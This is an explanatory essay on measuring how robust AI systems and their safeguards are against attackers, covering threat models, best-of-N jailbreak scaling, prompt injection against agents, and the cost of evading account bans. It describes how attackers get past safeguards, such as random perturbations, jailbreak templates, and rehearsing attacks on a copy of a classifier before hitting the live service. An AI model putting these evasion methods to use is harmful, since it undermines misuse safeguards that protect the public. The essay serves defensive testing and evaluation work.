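Preparing for the wrong attacker can make a system worse. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Many defences against tiny changes increase the number of ordinary mistakes, so they make this blind attack more successful. Suppose a defence loses $a$ points of accuracy when there is no attacker and gains $b$ points under attack. It improves average accuracy only if attackers send more than a share

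$$\pi = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

of the inputs. A loss of 5 points and a gain of 65, for example, give a break-even share of 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real image classifiers with the same break-even figure.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the one by Carlini and colleagues, partly disagrees. He thinks the number of errors a model makes usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models.

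Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. A security company also gave them data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the ones the team examined closely used tricks known for decades.

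Another case that Apruzzese and colleagues studied is Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The filter combines several layers to reach a verdict and doesn't return it immediately, so a spammer gets poor feedback. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. The researchers conclude that a query count leaves out the attacker's time and expertise.

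The phishing evidence is incomplete because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, and a successful gradient attack could produce a page that the detector confidently accepts. In its slides, the team answers the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence also dates from 2022, and searching now takes much less effort because of automated attackers.

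*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders get neither gradients nor replies from these systems, so blind changes are the most practical attack. This is a good reason to measure blind attacks on them, but it doesn't cover an attacker who buys the same detector and tests attacks on that copy first.

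The two kinds of test support different claims. If the strongest attacker succeeds, the system is not robust to that attacker, but the result doesn't show how often a customer with one complaint form would succeed. A realistic test estimates that rate, but the estimate no longer holds once attackers get better tools or a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a worst-case test of a car's vision system. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Companies can resolve most of the dispute by stating which claim they are making.

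### Writing down the real attacker

To adjust a test result, an operator first describes the attacker its system will face. The table gives typical descriptions of five attackers, which the operator should replace with the facts of its own service.

| Attacker | Feedback channel | Attempts | Rehearsal | Carry-over between targets | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Full text, sometimes with a notice that a filter blocked the request | Hundreds or more, within usage limits | On the live service, from any account | One jailbreak may work for many requests and users | Flags and account bans |
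| API customer who gets scores | Answers with probabilities | Many thousands, at a price | On the live service | Also to other companies' products built on the same model | Usage logs and billing details |
| Holder of open weights | Everything, including gradients | Limited only by hardware | Complete | To services that run the same or a similar model | None while the attacker works offline |
| Author of text that others' agents read | Nothing, or a delayed yes or no | One for each agent that reads each page | Possible if the attacker can get the same agent | High among users of one agent | Possible if the agent's operator reviews its actions |
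| Subject of an automated decision | The decision, and perhaps how long it took | One or a few | Possible if the attacker can rebuild the model and question | Among applicants who share a text | Known identity, sometimes human review |

When an attacker wants harmful answers from an open-weight model, the real target is the copy on their own computer, so a white-box test is realistic and its result needs no adjustment. If the same attacker wants to attack a company's service, they can develop the attack on their copy first, and the company may see only the finished version.

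The operator then fills in the same columns for the attacker in the published test. For example, the attacker in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) knows the user's current task, sees the agent's visible replies and actions, and learns after each prompt injection attempt whether it worked. Damianakis and Psounis warn that their success rates are not an estimate of the risk from real attackers or an upper limit on what other kinds of attacker could achieve.

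### When a test gives an upper or lower bound

Let $V$ be the success rate of the best possible attack under a given threat model, and $m$ the rate that the testers' attacks achieved. Suppose an operator has results for an attacker with a poorer channel than the real one and for an attacker with a richer channel, and everything else is equal. Apart from sampling and judging errors,

$$m_{\text{poor}} \le V_{\text{poor}} \le V_{\text{real}} \le V_{\text{rich}}, \qquad m_{\text{rich}} \le V_{\text{rich}}.$$

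A test that gives the attacker less feedback than a real attacker would get gives a lower bound on the risk. Static results like RAISED's are therefore lower bounds on the risk from any attacker who can practise.

The real attacker's success is at most $V_{\text{rich}}$, which nobody has measured. The measured rate $m_{\text{rich}}$ can replace it only if the testers' attack was close to the best possible. If that attack never succeeded, the formula gives only $V_{\text{rich}} \geq 0$, which is true of any system.

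A test bounds the risk from a real attacker only if the tester had richer access in every column of the table. For example, a test that revealed scores but allowed 15 attempts doesn't bound the risk from a chat user who sees only text but can try 1,000 times.

A measured resistance rate can be far from the rate against the best attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, which disguises where the planted text comes from. The general attacker could have used that technique throughout, so the 60% was only an upper bound on robustness, and the rate against the best attack was 36% or lower.

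*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, which enforces fixed rules about the tools an agent may use. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows about Progent could still use the ordinary attacks, so 2.6% can't be an upper bound on that attacker's success rate. The researchers say their result is consistent with such rules being harder to get around, but they don't claim it as proof.

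Besides running a failed attack on other targets, testers can plant a known weakness and see whether the attack finds it, or keep adding attempts until the success rate stops rising. None of these checks can prove that no better attack exists. A firm upper bound needs an argument that covers every attack, such as the one for a random six-digit code with a limit of 100 guesses.

### Adjusting the number of blind attempts

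The formula for repeated blind attempts, $1-(1-q)^k$, applies to a single goal with a chance $q$ per attempt. Goals usually differ in difficulty, and the correct average over $n$ goals is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar q)^k,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the $q_i$. Suppose half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is 1%, and putting that into the simple formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. The correct figure is 43%, because extra attempts do nothing for the impossible goals and are partly wasted on goals that the attacker has already reached.

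Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show the same pattern. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, prompt injections against it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate grew more slowly, even though the attacker was adaptive and later attempts may have been better than the first.

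An average per attempt can also mislead readers about which defence is better. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals against Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. A defence called SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But attackers achieved 12 of the goals against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The simple formula, which assumes all goals are equally hard, would have given 18 and 99.

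The classifier's failures were concentrated on a few goals, while SAGE's were spread out. Zhang and colleagues attribute SAGE's weakness to the model making a new, partly random safety decision each time, so an attacker can resubmit the same text and may get a different decision. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same input.

If a tester has made more blind attempts than the real attacker could, no model of difficulty is needed. Suppose $s$ of $M$ attempts at a goal succeeded. The chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success is

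$$1-\binom{M-s}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

If 2 of 100 attempts at a goal succeed, an attacker limited to 10 attempts has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester calculates this chance for each goal and averages the results. In a feedback-guided attack, the order of attempts matters, so the tester should instead count the goals reached by the tenth attempt. It is better still to run the attack again with a limit of 10, since an attacker with few attempts may plan differently.

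The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early experiments had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, which amounted to a single attempt. They recommend counting the distinct replies as a check, although a filter that always sends the same refusal will also produce identical replies.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of marking each harmless answer as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. A judge that treated any answer without a refusal phrase as a success counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language model with a detailed scoring guide counted half of them.

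Testers with white-box access can estimate a blind attacker's chances more directly. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, followed the likely continuations of a model's answer and added up the probability of the harmful ones. Four small open models scored the same on a standard test because each model's most likely answer to every request was a refusal. But the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and 21.1% for Mistral 7B.

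The ranking reversed when the team added 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest probability among them, which was 90.7% for Qwen and 78.2% for Mistral. A ranking based on attackers who repeat a plain request may therefore be wrong for attackers who know a few jailbreaks. The method discards unlikely continuations, so it can miss harmful answers that a very persistent attacker would eventually get.

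### Forecasting larger budgets

Testers often can't make as many attempts as a real attacker, so they extrapolate from fewer. The standard example is best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and random capitals, until one version works. The attacker uses the replies only to know when to stop. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the attack got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 41% of 159 harmful requests within 100 attempts each and 78% within 10,000. Asking once, without changes, worked for 0.6%.

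If all the requests had been equally hard, a 41% rate after 100 attempts would have grown to over 99% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ come from the data. With results from the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 text attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

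Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain such curves by differences between requests. They assume that the chances of success per attempt follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $F(n)$ is the share of requests that have resisted $n$ attempts, then for large budgets

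$$F(N) \approx F(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more requests that are very hard to jailbreak. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit an $\alpha$ of about 0.21, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 39% of the remaining resistance. Continuing the curve would give a success rate of about 87% after 100,000 attempts.

From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method had an error of 12.04 points. Feng and colleagues also show that the best attack can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes did worse than a trained attacking model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

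In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that $\alpha$ stays constant. In his model, the difficulty of requests follows a different distribution, and resistance falls faster as attempts add up. A curve fitted to early attempts would then underestimate later success, which may be why some forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low. Biroli predicted results for 10,000 attempts from at most 100, on small open models. Most of his experiments added noise to the language models' internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do.

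Both models assume that every request will eventually succeed. If some never do, the success rate levels off and the forecasts are too high. A tester who sees no success on a request in 100 attempts can't tell whether its chance of success per attempt is one in 1,000 or zero, so the tester should report a range for large numbers of attempts and state how far the forecast extends beyond the data.

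These forecasts also apply only to the attack that produced the data. When Hughes and colleagues combined best-of-N with a long series of example conversations, the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Biroli says his model doesn't describe attacks that learn between attempts. A test with the full budget is still the only direct evidence about those attacks.

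### Bans and rehearsal

Bans can make a large number of queries impractical. If an attack takes $Q$ queries, the service flags a share $f$ of them, and it closes an account after $b$ flags, the attacker needs about

$$A = \frac{Qf}{b}$$

accounts. UK AISI's automated search took about 660,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans. Suppose that a service flagged half of them and closed each account after ten flags. There would be 330,000 flags, so the attacker would need about 33,000 accounts, each lasting about 20 queries. At an assumed price of $1 per account, this would cost 100 times as much as the $330 the institute spent on queries.

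The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An attacker who redesigned the search so that the service flagged only 5% of queries, without needing extra queries, would need 3,300 accounts. But a monitor that compares accounts might stop the search long before it finished.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to measure how much account bans would slow an attacker without banning the testers. The testers keep their accounts, but the company tells them whenever a real user would have lost one and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If each account took an hour, 33,000 accounts would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. The penalty would be far smaller if the attacker could buy accounts in bulk.

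An attacker with a copy of the classifier can rehearse by sending the 660,000 queries to the copy and use the live service only for the finished attack. The live service then receives only a handful of requests from one account. The copy might come from published weights, a filter that the company also sells separately, or another product that uses the same safeguard with weaker enforcement.

An attacker can succeed even with a rough surrogate. Suppose that one in five attacks developed on it also works on the live service, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 14 attacks works is then just over 95%, because $0.8^{14}$ is about 0.04. If the service flags every failure, the attacker needs at most two accounts instead of 33,000. But if the attacks all fail for the same reason, sending more of them won't help.

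A tester can measure the effect of rehearsal in two stages. The attacker first uses the whole query budget on a copy of the system, then attacks a fresh instance of the live system with only the attempts and feedback a real attacker would have. The second stage should include any differences between the copy and the live system, such as safeguard updates, because an attack that worked on last month's copy may no longer work.

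Suppose a company runs an email assistant that never answers strangers. In a published test, an attacker with 100 scored attempts per task succeeded on 40% of tasks, and a fixed list of attacks succeeded on 2%. For a stranger, who gets no reply, 2% is a reasonable lower bound on the success rate if the list resembles what strangers send. The 40% is an upper bound only if the test's attack was close to the best possible.

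If anyone can subscribe to the assistant, the stranger can practise on their own inbox. Suppose the company finds that 60% of the successful attacks also work on someone else's inbox. An attacker who has practised on a task then has about a 24% chance of succeeding with a single email and no feedback. The company would therefore be wrong to rely on the 2% figure just because its assistant never replies.

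### Official guidance and company disclosures

NIST AI 100-2, the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, treats query access as one of an attacker's capabilities, separate from knowledge of the model. It notes that queries may return labels or confidence scores. It gives testers common terms but no standard number of attempts.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out five steps. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, apply them to a hypothetical AI company. The company specifies the attacker and the harm it wants to prevent, describes its safeguards, collects evidence about them in two steps, and combines the evidence into an argument that the risk is acceptable.

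The assumed attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and the testers must be at least as capable and well resourced. Each tester's results are used to draw a curve relating the time spent getting around the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The company then estimates how many novices would give up before spending that much time. This estimate relies on expert judgement, so it is much less certain than the test itself. The testers keep searching after release, because more people will be attacking the system and some will share what they find.

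AI companies now disclose more about attack attempts than they used to. Anthropic reports figures for Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so an operator can use the figure for the number of attempts closest to its own attacker's. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks in a more recent system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In its adaptive coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic deliberately gives the attacker more knowledge and more attempts than a real one would usually have.

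Google also reports the number of attempts, as in the 150-attempt results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and rewards its automated attacker for finding new techniques instead of new wordings. OpenAI also now requires its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to vary its strategies, because it settled on a narrow group of them when it trained against a single defender.

A success rate for each number of attempts doesn't show what would happen if the attacker saw less. To find out, companies would have to repeat the test with part of the feedback removed, as Google did when it hid the target's reasoning. They would also have to keep the cap on the attacker's computing the same, because a 2026 UK AISI study of AI agents found that raising this cap changed the agents' measured capability.

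### A reporting checklist

A robustness report should include:

- who the expected attacker is and how the test's attacker differs, for each column of the table above;
- everything the attacker saw after an attempt, including block notices, response times and scores from a judge;
- the share of goals reached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and at the full budget, with the number of goals tested;
- the result of the same attack with the same number of attempts but no feedback;
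- the result of the same attack on the undefended system;
- what the attacker knew about the design, and how much computing and human time the attack took;
- how many queries the service flagged, whether the testers were exempt from bans, and how many accounts a real attacker would have needed;
- how often attacks developed on a copy worked on the live system;
- how the testers judged success, and how many successes a person checked.
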